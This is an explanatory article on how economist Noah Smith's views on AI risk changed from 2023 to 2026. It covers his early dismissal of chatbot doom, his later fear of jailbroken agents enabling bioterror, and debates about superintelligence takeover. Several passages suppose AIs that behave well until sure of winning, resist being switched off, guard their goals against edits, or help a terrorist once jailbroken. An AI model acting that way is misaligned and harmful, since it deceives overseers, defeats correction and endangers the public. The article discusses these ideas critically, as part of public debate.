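# Noah Smith's changing views on AI takeover, bioweapons and misuse, 2023–2026

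## Smith's 2023 case that chatbots could not end humanity

Noah Smith is an American economist and blogger who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter on economics and current events. According to the Wikipedia article *Noah Smith (writer)*, he has a physics degree from Stanford and a doctorate in economics from the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University, and wrote a column for Bloomberg until 2021, when he left to work on the newsletter full time. Noahpinion had 441,000 subscribers by early 2026, according to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith does not work in AI or biology, and has said so when writing about them.

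In March 2023, Smith argued that the AI systems then causing alarm had no plausible way to end humanity. By August 2026, in *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), he gave AI-enabled bioterror about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization. In December, he introduced *AI biosecurity* (2026), a video talk with the writer Ramez Naam, by calling AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity.

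The AI systems at issue in 2023 were large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text, including computer code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a chatbot built on an LLM. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that could do the full range of human mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of it.

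People who fear an AI catastrophe may have in mind an AI takeover, in which an AI acts on its own aims to disempower or kill humanity, or misuse, in which people direct an AI to do the harm. Either could cause a plague. An AI might order the virus because humans obstruct its aims or because a terrorist told it to. Giving the AI harmless aims would prevent the takeover, but not the terrorist's attack if the AI also obeys any user. AI companies build in safeguards against such requests, and getting an AI to ignore those safeguards is called a jailbreak.

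A few more terms recur in Smith's later posts. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Vibe-coding means describing the software one wants in plain language and letting an AI write the code. A supervirus, in Smith's usage, is an engineered virus able to bring down civilization. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The estimate means little unless one knows whether the catastrophe is extinction or civilizational collapse, which is the end of organized industrial society with some human survivors.

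Smith's first text on the subject was Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). The dated comments on an older copy, Noahpinion (2023), are all from 8 March 2023, so he posted it that day or just before. *How I would regulate AI* followed in 2024 and *My thoughts on AI safety* in 2025, after which he wrote about the subject more often. Readers of the gloomy *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) asked what had changed his mind, and he answered within days in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Personal Learnings' *Noahpinion*, an index of the newsletter, dates that answer to 16 February 2026 and *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* to 6 March. Some of the later posts are about how people discuss the danger: *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) and *Does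 it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Smith also gave Shapira two interviews. The Doom Debates podcast listing dates the first to 5 January 2026, but Shapira places it in December 2025.

| Date | Text | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| On or just before 8 March 2023 | *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* | Chatbots have no plausible way to end humanity |
| 2024 | *How I would regulate AI* | No Skynet soon, but nobody knows what GPT-4 could do for a villain |
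| 15 December 2025 | *My thoughts on AI safety* | He is not very afraid that a superintelligence will destroy humanity |
| December 2025 or 5 January 2026 | First Doom Debates interview | He puts the risk of human extinction at 0.1% |
| 13 February 2026 | *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* | Humanity's destiny is mostly out of its own hands |
| 16 February 2026 | *Updated thoughts on AI risk* | AI bioterrorism tops his list of worries |
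| Early 2026, after 16 February | Second Doom Debates interview | He puts the risk of civilizational collapse or worse at about 10% |
| 6 March 2026 | *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* | AI agents are becoming weapons, and everyone has them |
| 26 March 2026 | *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* | AI firms advertise that their product may ruin or kill the customer |
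| 28 August 2026 | *Here's how we're all going to die* | About 10% for collapse through AI bioterror, 30% for world-changing destruction |
| 14 September 2026 | *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* | Skeptics and China both need to be properly scared |
| 20 November 2026 | *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* | Runaway self-improvement may be the wrong frame for AI safety |
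| 4 December 2026 | *AI biosecurity: What can we do?* | AI biosecurity is the most pressing issue there is |

### Why an LLM was not an AGI

The chatbots then on sale had made many people feel that the end was near, and Smith wrote his 2023 post to counter that feeling. ChatGPT had been public for a few months, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had frightened people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that a superintelligence would kill everyone, was the most prominent person raising the alarm. Smith acknowledged at the start of the post that Yudkowsky was not referring to the existing chatbots.

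Smith began by separating LLMs from AGI. He argued that people fear AGI because nobody can forecast what a much smarter mind will want, and that they carried this fear over to LLMs because LLMs converse well. Humans who converse well can usually also tell fact from fiction and look after their own interests, so people assume the same of LLMs. Smith compared this to the gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where we see the hand and assume there is an arm. The LLMs of early 2023 conversed well but lacked the other abilities people associate with it. They could not do physics, play Go or make art, so engineers had to use different models for those tasks. He allowed that engineers might one day build an AGI by combining enough models with a good rule for choosing among them.

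Smith argued that LLMs also lacked autonomy. Humans act spontaneously, he said, because they constantly receive input from sights, sounds, conversations and their own thoughts. An LLM took in one narrow kind of input and ran only when somebody prompted it. Someone could leave it running, at great expense, but he saw no reason to expect it to produce anything except more text. He thought this ruled out a scenario, partly due to Yudkowsky, in which AIs steal millions from a bank, pose as researchers, get a lab to build a super bacterium and pay someone to release it. An LLM could not use a banking system or change its IP address, he argued, unless people built and trained it specifically to do so.

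That "unless" matters because an LLM's access to a bank account depends on what companies have set up so far, rather than on whether the technology has human-like intelligence. Smith admitted that engineers might provide that access, but he judged LLMs nowhere close, and his whole argument depended on that judgement about timing.

### Six ways to die

Next he listed the ways humanity could die out within a short time: nuclear war, bioweapons, other catastrophes on the scale of an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots and major environmental disaster. An LLM would have to cause one of these by controlling machines, teaching people or persuading them.

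Smith thought it would be absurd to let a nuclear launch depend on a chatbot's typed answer, and that people foolish enough to arrange this were far more likely to launch the missiles themselves. If a military did give AI control of its missiles, it would almost certainly use a quantitative system that took inputs other than text. He thought that risk was worth worrying about, but that LLMs did not increase it. Robots do not act by reading and interpreting text, so he saw no way for an LLM to command one.

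Smith conceded that LLMs, if they became autonomous, could technically persuade people into war, terrorism, mass suicide or environmental ruin. But he argued that cults, drugs, despots and depression already drive people to self-destruction, and that if the safeguards on our weapons cannot withstand those, some zealot will eventually get through. He wanted effort to go into making command and control robust to human craziness, and thought slowing AI down was irrelevant.

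This argument goes wrong at "eventually", because a disaster that could happen without LLMs may still become more likely with them. To use made-up numbers, if the chance that some fanatic talks his way to catastrophe were 0.1% a year, it would be about 10% over a century. If persuasive machines raised the yearly chance to 1%, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Smith treats these two risks as the same when he concludes that, if mere talk could destroy humanity, "we were never going to make it anyway".

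### The search-engine argument

Teaching was the route that mattered for bioweapons, and here Smith gave the most ground at the start. Could an LLM teach terrorists and rogue states to make weapons of mass destruction? "Probably," he answered. He thought it would make no difference, for these reasons:

1. If a chatbot gives the right method, it took that method from the web, books or papers.
2. A determined literature search would have found the same method with no chatbot.
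3. So the chatbot works as a search engine. Terrorists might find their answers twice as fast as with Google.
4. Finding them twice as fast does not change existential risk.

Smith added that chatbots often make things up, so terrorists who relied on one would probably waste their resources or blow themselves up. That was a reasonable expectation given how error-prone chatbots were in early 2023.

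The first premise is true only if a model can do no more than repeat what it has read. A model that adapts a known method to new materials, or designs something, does more than retrieve information. In the second premise, the word "determined" understates what a searcher needs. A search engine returns documents, but the searcher must still know which to trust, fill in what they leave out, and work out why an experiment failed. Few people can do that, and very few of those want to kill millions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same point in an essay quoted at length on Noahpinion three years later. He argued that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that safety has depended on keeping the ability within a small, highly trained group. Smith's third step is wrong to count the hours that each attacker saves, because if a chatbot supplies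 the ability, the number of possible attackers goes up. Experiments are needed to measure how much models help a novice in a laboratory, and in March 2023 Smith offered no data on this.

Some of Smith's readers reached a similar conclusion with a better argument. One had remarked that the bank-robbing bioterrorist AI was pretty much a chatbot with a couple of extra capabilities. A reply pointed out that one of those capabilities was working out which strings of DNA make a super pathogen. Another commenter held that no intelligence could do that by reasoning alone, because it would take many new experiments, which would raise suspicion. Unlike the search-engine argument, this one would still hold for a model that reasons brilliantly. It fails if existing data are enough, as someone in the same thread suspected because the smallpox genome is known, or if laboratories will run the experiments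 without asking questions.

### The first misdeed

In the post's last argument, Smith wrote that if an LLM became autonomous and malicious, it could destroy humanity only if that was among the very first bad things it talked people into. If it started with something smaller, such as telling people to bet all their money on GameStop shares or cut off a leg, human organizations would hear of it and be on guard. He thought they were mostly forewarned already, since everyone knew that LLMs were unreliable and could quickly start acting evil.

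This argument works only if small harms come first, people notice them and trace them to an AI, and the precautions they then take are good enough. A clumsy system that misbehaves at random would probably cause small harms first. A system able to plan could follow the same reasoning and behave well until it was sure of winning, so the argument is much stronger for the LLMs of 2023 than for the AGI that Smith had set aside. It is weaker still for misuse, because a human who wants to end the world has no reason to cause a smaller harm first, as in the GameStop example.

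Smaller crimes by other people might still provide a warning in time, and Smith still makes a version of the argument that relies on such warnings. He told Shapira in early 2026 that cases of AI agents going off track lower his P(doom), partly because institutions rarely act on a danger until a small version of it has hurt someone. He gave the example of fertilizer. Anyone could have calculated its explosive power, but the FBI started watching bulk purchases only after Timothy McVeigh's bombing.

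### What readers objected

Critics in the comments complained that Smith had attacked a view almost nobody held. One reader wrote that people in AI safety saw LLMs as a milestone on the way to more powerful systems and were not afraid of the current ones. Smith replied in the comment threads at Noahpinion that he had met enough people who were freaked out by LLMs to think a calming post worth writing. He also argued that calling LLMs a milestone assumes that all AI sits on a single line of intelligence with AGI further along it, whereas he thought LLMs and AGI differed in kind. The first reply is fair, but it concedes most of the critics' point, because the post addressed a popular fear and not the specialists' fear. Smith called AGI itself too science-fictional for anyone to reach solid conclusions about.

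The second reply was hard to reconcile with Smith's own text. He had written that stitching enough models together might yield an AGI, and a reader asked how LLMs could fail to be a step toward it if one would probably be among those models. Others disputed the idea that each new skill needs a new model. LLMs had learned to translate without being explicitly trained to, and DeepMind's Gato, a single network, could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. A commenter on the other side wondered whether LLMs were a dead end that would draw money away from approaches that might work. Nobody could settle the question in March 2023, but later progress has counted against Smith's list of things LLMs could not do. In November 2026 Smith himself quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium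 Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The post's claim that an LLM has no way to tell a robot what to do was already false when it appeared. In 2022 Google had used a language model to let a robot called SayCan follow high-level commands. Microsoft had got an LLM to write control code for a real drone, and Google had just published PaLM-E, which used a model trained on both text and images to control a robot. A reader who listed these examples added that none of the systems was an agent in its own right and that they mostly followed orders. These systems therefore did not bring extermination by robots any closer.

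The most fundamental objection was about code. One reader pointed out that people also write programs in language, and that language can serve as the interface between quite different systems. A model that only talks can therefore act through anything that executes what it writes. Another reader asked how the post would change in light of Toolformer, a method for letting LLMs use outside tools, if one of those tools could run code. Smith answered that Toolformer was a step toward the multi-functional AI he had distinguished from LLMs. This preserved his thesis by definition, since anything an LLM did beyond talking no longer counted as the LLM's doing. He later conceded this objection, writing in Noahpinion in February 2026 that he would have been right about "chatbots" and was wrong to say "LLMs". He did not concede the strawman charge, and on robots he still expected AI to need human hands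 for years.

Two other comments look good in hindsight. One reader liked Smith's point about the cost of leaving an LLM running but expected companies to pay it, because an AI that works alone is worth more than one that needs supervision. Finance had already adopted systems that work alone, with accidents such as the Flash Crash. The other commenter argued that hackers could start a nuclear war without access to the launch button, by faking an incoming first strike and provoking a real response, and cited Operation Orchard, in which Israel fed false information to Syria's air defenses. Smith's post had considered only an AI that people put in charge of the weapons. Other readers admired the post, including one who thought Smith had conceded too much, since nothing on his list except an asteroid would end humanity.

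### The middle position of 2024

*How I would regulate AI* repeated the forecast that mattered most to Smith, that humanity would not soon face an AI like Skynet, which turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. But he now began by observing that people have used nearly every powerful technology destructively, and that it made sense to think about rules before they used AI that way too.

Smith approved of President Biden's October 2023 executive order as a light touch. Its main protection against existential risk was mandatory safety testing of large models. He doubted that California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, could work as written. The bill would impose safety requirements on companies that build such models and make them liable for part of the costs if a model caused major havoc. As Smith read it, companies would have to know what a model could do before they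 trained it, and he did not think anyone could know that. Even after OpenAI's GPT-4 had been out for over a year, he did not believe anyone knew whether it could cause catastrophic harm "in the hands of the right villain". He therefore expected companies to issue assurances of total safety that nobody could check. He thought the bill would not slow innovation much or do much about the real risks, which the companies were already trying to limit.

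Smith used the remark about GPT-4 to argue against the bill, but it also weakens his own search-engine argument. If an LLM can give a villain only what a good library already holds, then GPT-4 is about as dangerous as a good library, and we would know roughly how dangerous it is. Smith seems to have stopped relying on that premise by 2024, though he did not say so, and the uncertainty about GPT-4's danger did not yet frighten him.

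Between that post and December 2025, Smith appears to have written little on catastrophic risk. The Personal Learnings index runs from October 2024 to June 2026, and the AI posts it lists for 2025 are about jobs, AI as a new way of doing science, and Americans' dislike of the technology. Its first entry on risk is from February 2026. The index is selective and omits *My thoughts on AI safety*, so it may omit other posts on risk. But the omitted post also suggests that he had written little on the subject. Smith opened it by saying he had just had a productive discussion of AI safety at a Christmas party, "something I never expected to do", because what a superintelligence might do had always seemed unknowable to him.

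## What changed his mind in early 2026

In his December 2025 post, Smith promised to explain why he was "not very afraid" that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and what did scare him about AI. Two months later, his tone was much darker. After his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, he remarked that a tiger would have killed him. He wrote that people would from now on be "sleeping next to a tiger", because AI was overtaking them in intelligence. AI agents could work on longer and longer tasks and were taking over software engineering. Human engineers still checked the code, but he thought paying them to do so would soon make no economic sense.

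### A bad mood and a real change

When readers asked what had changed his mind, Smith first answered in Noahpinion that his rabbit had been sick and he had been grumpy. He had grown up on science fiction and had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity one day. He usually pictured a future like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where AIs run civilization and look after humans who no longer have much to do, but his bad mood had led him to make that same future sound worse.

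The mood explains only what Smith wrote about humanity losing control of its destiny. He distinguished this from the kind of risk that "would kill us instead of just rendering us comfortably impotent", and he gave reasons for having become a lot more worried about that kind since 2023.

His 2023 post had treated LLMs as things that talk. He now wrote that he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and an easier one to learn, because one can verify whether a program works. Developers can therefore train a model on programming tasks by rewarding solutions that pass a check. Smith thought this kind of training was the most important advance behind vibe-coding. That training did not exist in early 2023, but he said he probably should have seen vibe-coding coming.

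In his defense, Smith quoted a scenario Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, in which an AI also needs a human to do its physical work. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because Yudkowsky's AI goes online, deals with companies and bribes somebody, and Smith had argued in his 2023 post that LLMs could not do such things.

### Three dangers in order

Smith ranked a robot uprising last among the risks. To do without people, an AI would have to control mining, chipmaking, data center construction and robot manufacturing, which together would let it reproduce itself. Robotics was still rudimentary and AI lacked long-term memory, so he expected AI to need human labor for years. He also thought an AI able to do all this would prefer to coexist with humans, as he had argued in December.

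Smith next described a danger he had left off his 2023 list. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and he expected AI to write all of that software fairly soon. If an AI then stopped the machines, people would begin to starve within weeks. E. M. Forster told a similar story in "The Machine Stops" in 1909, and Smith was annoyed with himself for not having thought of the danger.

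People could restart the machines if they still understood the code, but Smith feared they would lose the skill. He cited a randomized trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use a new Python library, some with AI help and some without. On a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier, the AI group scored 17% lower, or nearly two letter grades. This is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI helps them with it. The trial did not follow participants for years, so it cannot show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. A commenter at Noahpinion doubted that the skill would vanish, since schools still teach arithmetic decades after calculators replaced clerks who did sums by hand.

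Smith ranked this danger below bioterrorism because no company had a monopoly on AI. If one model sabotaged the tractors, people could probably use another to repair them, unless the models colluded or the rogue one locked everybody out.

AI bioterrorism was his top concern. He thought hunting people down with robots would be fairly hard and starving them somewhat easier, but Covid had shown how vulnerable humans are to a new virus. In the attack he imagined, one person who wants humanity dead gets past an AI's safeguards and has it create superviruses. The competition between AI companies that reassured him about tractors doesn't reduce this risk, because every additional capable model gives such a person another set of safeguards to try.

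The best evidence he cited was a test that *Time* magazine had reported on almost a year before. A team from SecureBio (a pandemic-prevention nonprofit), the Center for AI Safety, MIT and Brazil's UFABC university had consulted virologists to write very hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. A search engine rarely explains why a particular experiment failed, so these results count against Smith's 2023 claim that a chatbot would only save terrorists some time. But a model's high score does not show that a beginner could do the lab work by following its answers.

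### Taking humans out of the loop

Smith also asked GPT-5.2 about the risk. According to its answers, the chance that one compromised laboratory would enable a catastrophic engineered outbreak was "still low, but not negligible", and the chance of extinction was lower. AI could help make new viruses faster, according to the model, but somebody still had to test them in real experiments. The model's safeguards soon ended the conversation, which Smith found encouraging.

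GPT-5.2's recommendations also included keeping humans in the loop of biological research. Smith doubted that laboratories worldwide, including in China, would do so when full automation would make them more productive and competitive. He thought economic forces would push people out of the loop wherever data are plentiful, outputs are verifiable and nothing physical slows the work down. Replacing human technicians would save time and money, but it would also remove people who might ask what an order is for. The resulting system would be efficient but fragile, like the just-in-time supply chains that broke down in 2020.

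Software meets all three of Smith's conditions, but virology meets them poorly. Checking a new virus takes slow physical experiments. One commenter argued that a thousand things have to go right before a virus can replicate, and that anything less than a godlike AI would have to troubleshoot most of them in the real world. Economic pressure may still remove people from laboratories, since robots can do experiments too, but how fast AI took over coding is a poor guide to how soon this will happen.

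### Chatbot, genie, god

In his second Doom Debates interview, released on 17 March 2026, Smith described his mistake differently. He told Shapira that he had never thought AI agents would remain incapable, but had imagined that their goals would come less from outside than they now do. When somebody tells an agent to create a website, it does so and rarely strays from the task.

Smith expected AI to develop from chatbot to genie to god. A genie can do a great deal and work unsupervised for a long time, but it takes its goals from whoever commands it. A god would have a will and stable goals of its own. Smith considered the genie more dangerous because some of the people commanding genies would want to kill us, while a god would have little reason to. The economist Chad Jones had similarly told him that the really bad possibilities of AI now seemed likely to arrive before the really good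 ones.

He also argued from history that new technologies do their worst damage early on. Industrial technology led to wars that killed tens of millions in the first half of the twentieth century. The nuclear powers built about 70,000 strategic weapons before they decided to cut back. Shapira doubted that AI would follow any of these patterns, and Smith agreed that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened.

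Smith's genie is dangerous because it obeys its user. An AI that obeyed only its maker would make us safer, because it would refuse to help a terrorist. Smith's argument therefore also depends on jailbreaks remaining possible. He accepted this, and said his P(doom) would fall if someone showed him that agents were incredibly hard to jailbreak.

His estimate would also fall if he learned that a supervirus will always be very hard to engineer, even if his view of AI stayed the same. He saw no other likely way for humanity to die. An army of killer robots was a distant second, and he had dropped nuclear war, which was first on his 2023 list. He would be surprised if all of today's nuclear weapons killed more than 150 million people, and he expected no nuclear winter, although some climate scientists have published models that predict one. Almost all of his estimate therefore depends on a question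 of biology, a subject he told Shapira he had a lot to learn about.

Disobedient agents lower Smith's P(doom) for two reasons. They cause small incidents that warn society, and an agent that does not do exactly what it is told might refuse a monstrous order. He compared such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm.

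But an agent can also stray in a harmful direction. Smith's second most likely route to doom was an agent that misreads a harmless instruction as an order to do something catastrophic. He also pointed out that an agent can be sloppy "and still kill the world", because that takes far less reliability than driving a car down the street. If so, an agent's occasional errors offer little protection against somebody who can keep trying.

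### Where the 10% came from

The title of the interview advertised a tenfold rise in Smith's P(doom), but the figures in it refer to different outcomes and different causes:

| Estimate | Outcome | Cause | How it came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Human extinction | Mainly superintelligence | Shapira recalled it from the first interview, and Smith agreed |
| About 1% | Civilizational collapse | Mainly superintelligence | Smith supplied it in the second interview, looking back |
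| About 10% | Extinction or collapse | AI that obeys people | Smith's new estimate |
| No figure | Collapse without recovery | AI that obeys people | Shapira suggested 5%, and Smith said he could not give a useful number |

The tenfold rise is from about 1% to about 10%. Smith agreed when Shapira proposed "ten X", but he had not become ten times as worried about any single danger. He had added a danger he had previously given little thought. For a superintelligence, he said the old numbers were "still pretty much where I am". The new 10% is not comparable with the old 0.1%, which covers only extinction. Smith gave no new figure for extinction alone and no time frame for any of these estimates.

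The interview became confusing when Shapira asked what Smith would have said a year earlier. "Probably about ten percent," Smith answered, and Shapira replied that he had thought they were announcing a big update. Smith then explained that he would have reached 10% in the first interview if somebody had shown him what agents would be like. He already knew about the danger of viruses then, so the new information was about AI. He also told Shapira that Shapira was not good at asking about conditional probabilities.

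Smith said he arrived at 10% by questioning the best AI models at length. They started at 1.5%, and he "badgered" them with one consideration after another until they reached 10%. He could not get them much higher. He thought the models were reluctant to tell people that AI would kill them, which would make their first answer too low. But chatbots often give way to a persistent user, and he pressed them only to raise their estimate, so the procedure cannot show whether 10% is closer to the truth than 1.5%.

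Smith then looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose estimates clustered around zero and around 10%. He concluded that we had "better act as if the ten percenters are right". That may be a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be, but it does not make 10% more likely to be correct than zero. The study also predated the agents that had changed his mind. His 10% is best read as a sign that the danger no longer feels small to him, which is close to how he put it.

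Shapira put his own P(doom) at about 50%, by which he meant a catastrophe with no survivors, but he still congratulated Smith. He said that people who think publicly about AI doom almost never make a big update, and he thanked Smith for making his in public. Smith replied that the difference between 10% and 50% hardly mattered for the direction of policy, because 10% already justified drastic action, though he did not know which action. A couple of years earlier he would have said that people were about as scared as they should be, but he now thought they were not scared enough.

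### A weapon in everyone's hands

On 6 March, between the February post and the release of the interview, Smith wrote about regulation in Noahpinion. The Pentagon had just stopped working with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk, after a dispute in which the company worried about autonomous drones and mass surveillance. Smith sided with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that no state can let a private company control something as powerful as nuclear weapons. On this view, a state without a monopoly on force cannot enforce its laws or protect anyone.

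That made Smith wonder why the public is allowed to have such a weapon. It had made little sense to call a chatbot a weapon when it could only teach or persuade people to do harm, but agents can carry out the harm. Besides bioterrorism, he listed cyberattacks that crash cars, industrial robots turned against people, and fake messages telling military units that they are under attack. One of his readers had raised a similar possibility in 2023. Smith noted that Americans can legally own guns but not working tanks, and he expected agents to become more dangerous than either. Americans can also own cars, which can kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them. He took this comparison seriously because agents promise similar economic benefits.

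But he suspected that the real reason for the lack of rules was that nobody had yet used an agent to commit a massacre, just as the world did not grasp how destructive an airliner could be until September 11. He thought an attack with AI agents was extremely likely because people eventually find a destructive use for every technology, and he feared that agents were improving so fast that the first attack could be enormous. That fear is in tension with his hope that small incidents will serve as warnings, because the small incidents would have to come first.

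After a commenter brought up radio-controlled planes, Smith acknowledged that hobby drones are an exception to his rule. Governments restricted drones almost from the start, though probably because of nuisance and privacy. He wondered whether people would support rules for AI agents if they heard that an agent could flood their email or hack the cameras in their house. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explained political inaction differently. He blamed sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash, after which politicians became more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks.

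Smith thought Amodei's essay did not go far enough, because Amodei imagined an AI that teaches a terrorist, not one that does the work itself. His own example was Eric, an angry teenager with a jailbroken agent. Smith first wrote a much more detailed prompt for Eric, then deleted it because of the "tiny, tiny chance" that someone might try it. In 2023 he had argued that a chatbot's instructions make no difference to a determined terrorist. He evidently no longer believed that, at least about instructions to an agent.

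### What readers answered

Asia Times republished the February post containing the warning, and Smith discussed bioterrorism at the 2026 American Dynamism Summit in Washington. The talk is listed in Poddtoppen's *What AI Means for Anthropic, Washington, and Jobs*.

Many commenters on the February post at Noahpinion thought he had fallen for hype about AI coding. One software engineer could not get agents to solve complex problems without staying heavily involved. Another reader cited a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, and someone replied that the trial predated the agentic tools. An engineer who kept about four complex tasks running in parallel reported needing to intervene less and less.

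Another reader called the post overheated, with "too many unexamined assumptions to name". Someone replied that vibe-coding and automated biology were reason enough to worry, even without assuming AGI. Readers with more specific doubts questioned how much AI adds. They asked why no biologist had made a dangerous virus if a biologist could already do so. One answer was that almost nobody combines the knowledge, the equipment and the wish to end humanity. A skeptic then asked whether someone unable to earn a biology doctorate and join a laboratory could jailbreak an AI and obtain the equipment. That is a good question about Eric, and Smith would have to reply that the agent does most of this for him. The argument then returns to what laboratories will do without human checks.

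A commenter on Smith's March Noahpinion post, who worked in immunology, told him that he was "drastically overestimating the risk". The commenter argued that robotics lagged far behind AI, so any suitable laboratory would need human staff, and that governments tightly control such laboratories and the materials they use. The objection is strong if the attack is supposed to happen in 2026. Smith had set his story one to three years ahead, but he had not shown that those safeguards would be gone by then.

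Several readers of the February post pointed out that defenders have AI too. One expected far more money to go into finding vaccines and treatments than into designing viruses. Another replied that a new medicine still has to go through clinical trials. Even with better AI, defenders may lose time to these trials, which an attacker doesn't have to run.

Others thought Smith was worried about the wrong people. One reader wrote that an authoritarian elite may come to see its population as a cost once robots and AI can do all the work. Another, who had criticized Smith's AI posts in 2023 and now thanked him for the update, feared the head of an AI company could use an obedient AI to seize power. This is also a genie problem, but rules that keep agents away from the public would not solve it and might make it worse by leaving the agents with a few powerful people.

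Smith's March post ended without a proposal. A reader asked what kind of regulation would stop Eric while still giving everyone else the productivity gains. The reader had thought about it for a year without finding a good answer, and had concluded that society should make it illegal or impossible to build such powerful AI.

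## Why he still doubts a takeover by superintelligence

In early 2026 Smith added a danger from AI that obeys people, but he barely changed his mind about a superintelligence with its own aims, the subject of his December 2025 post *My thoughts on AI safety*. He opened that post by doubting that anyone could say much about such a superintelligence. He wrote that people who ask what a godlike AI would do are like ants five million years ago asking what humans might do to their anthills in 2025. He agreed that such an AI might kill everyone and knew of no law of the universe that forbids it.

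Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Smith objected that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. He suggested that video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children, and that universal literacy and low child mortality may already have condemned humanity to dwindle. He argued that a species that always refused such risks would never have taken up farming. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he later described AI as a gamble, with stagnation as the alternative.

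The stagnation argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to forbid every technology that might be fatal, but Yudkowsky and Soares object to one particular technology, which they think will very probably kill everyone. A government could ban it and still allow video games and tractors. The argument therefore works only if the danger is small, and the ant analogy doesn't show that it is. If a superintelligence's wishes are unknowable, Smith's 0.1% estimate for extinction is as hard to defend as Yudkowsky's near certainty. People also flatten anthills when they pour foundations, without any ill will toward the ants, and Yudkowsky fears a superintelligence would treat people in much the same way.

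### Why it might leave us alone

Smith kept his main argument for paying subscribers, under the heading "Stoner kids, Singapore, and French forests", and has only summarized it in public. In February he wrote in Noahpinion that by the time an AI could control the whole physical world, it would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide, because both sides gain from it. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expected the same of smarter AI.

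Smith could mean that an AI becomes kinder as it gets smarter, or that it stays indifferent to us and finds peace more profitable. The evidence about people only weakly supports the first reading, because it comes from a single species whose members are mostly born with some sympathy and grow up among others who can punish them. Rich countries also have practical reasons for peace, since they trade with each other and can do each other great damage. A superintelligence facing humanity would be more like a strong society meeting a much weaker one. Smith himself compared a robot uprising to what European settlers, who were the richer side, did to Native Americans.

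Yudkowsky had already answered the argument from profit in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that this compares trading with not trading, and leaves out taking what the other party owns. Ricardo's law did not stop people from sending horses to glue factories once there were cars. Suppose a valley is worth 10 a year to an AI that trades with its inhabitants, and 100 if the AI removes them and fills the valley with solar panels. The AI does better by trading only if removing them takes resources worth more than 90 a year, and a superintelligence might need far less.

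Smith expects many godlike AIs, and several of them might restrain one another, but they might also divide the territory among themselves. In June 2026, Shapira defended the claim in *Will AI actually destroy humanity* that "the equilibrium is lethal" even with superintelligences that share human goals. Smith's hope requires a balance among AIs that lets people survive when they can no longer defend themselves.

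### Could an AI make itself harmless?

In the case against Smith, a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In Go, for example, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. The paper argues that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong, because developers train an AI without choosing the goals it ends up with. In this sense AI is "grown" rather than "crafted", a distinction that Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) explored with Soares. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet those descendants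 invented contraception. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the resources people need to live and would stop people from interfering. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods, and they think only an aggressive policy response can avert it.

Smith told Shapira that this reasoning takes a danger nobody can formally disprove and treats it as certain. His criticism is unfair, because the argument is about what is likely. But he was right that nobody has observed a superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky's side relies heavily on thought experiments such as the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns the world into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

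In their first interview, Smith and Shapira argued about whether an AI that started with bad goals could become peaceful. Shapira later described the question as whether an AI that nobody programmed to be good would modify itself to be good, or at least non-threatening, and Smith thought it would.

According to the chapter titles in the Doom Debates listing, they argued about instrumental convergence and reflective stability. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals call for the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both achieve more if they had more computers and nobody could switch them off. Reflective stability means that an agent able to rewrite itself keeps its goals. For example, an AI that cares only about proving theorems would decline an edit that made it care about people too. It would judge the edit by its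 current goal, and after the edit it would spend time on people and prove fewer theorems. If this is right, more intelligence makes an AI better at protecting its goals, whatever they are.

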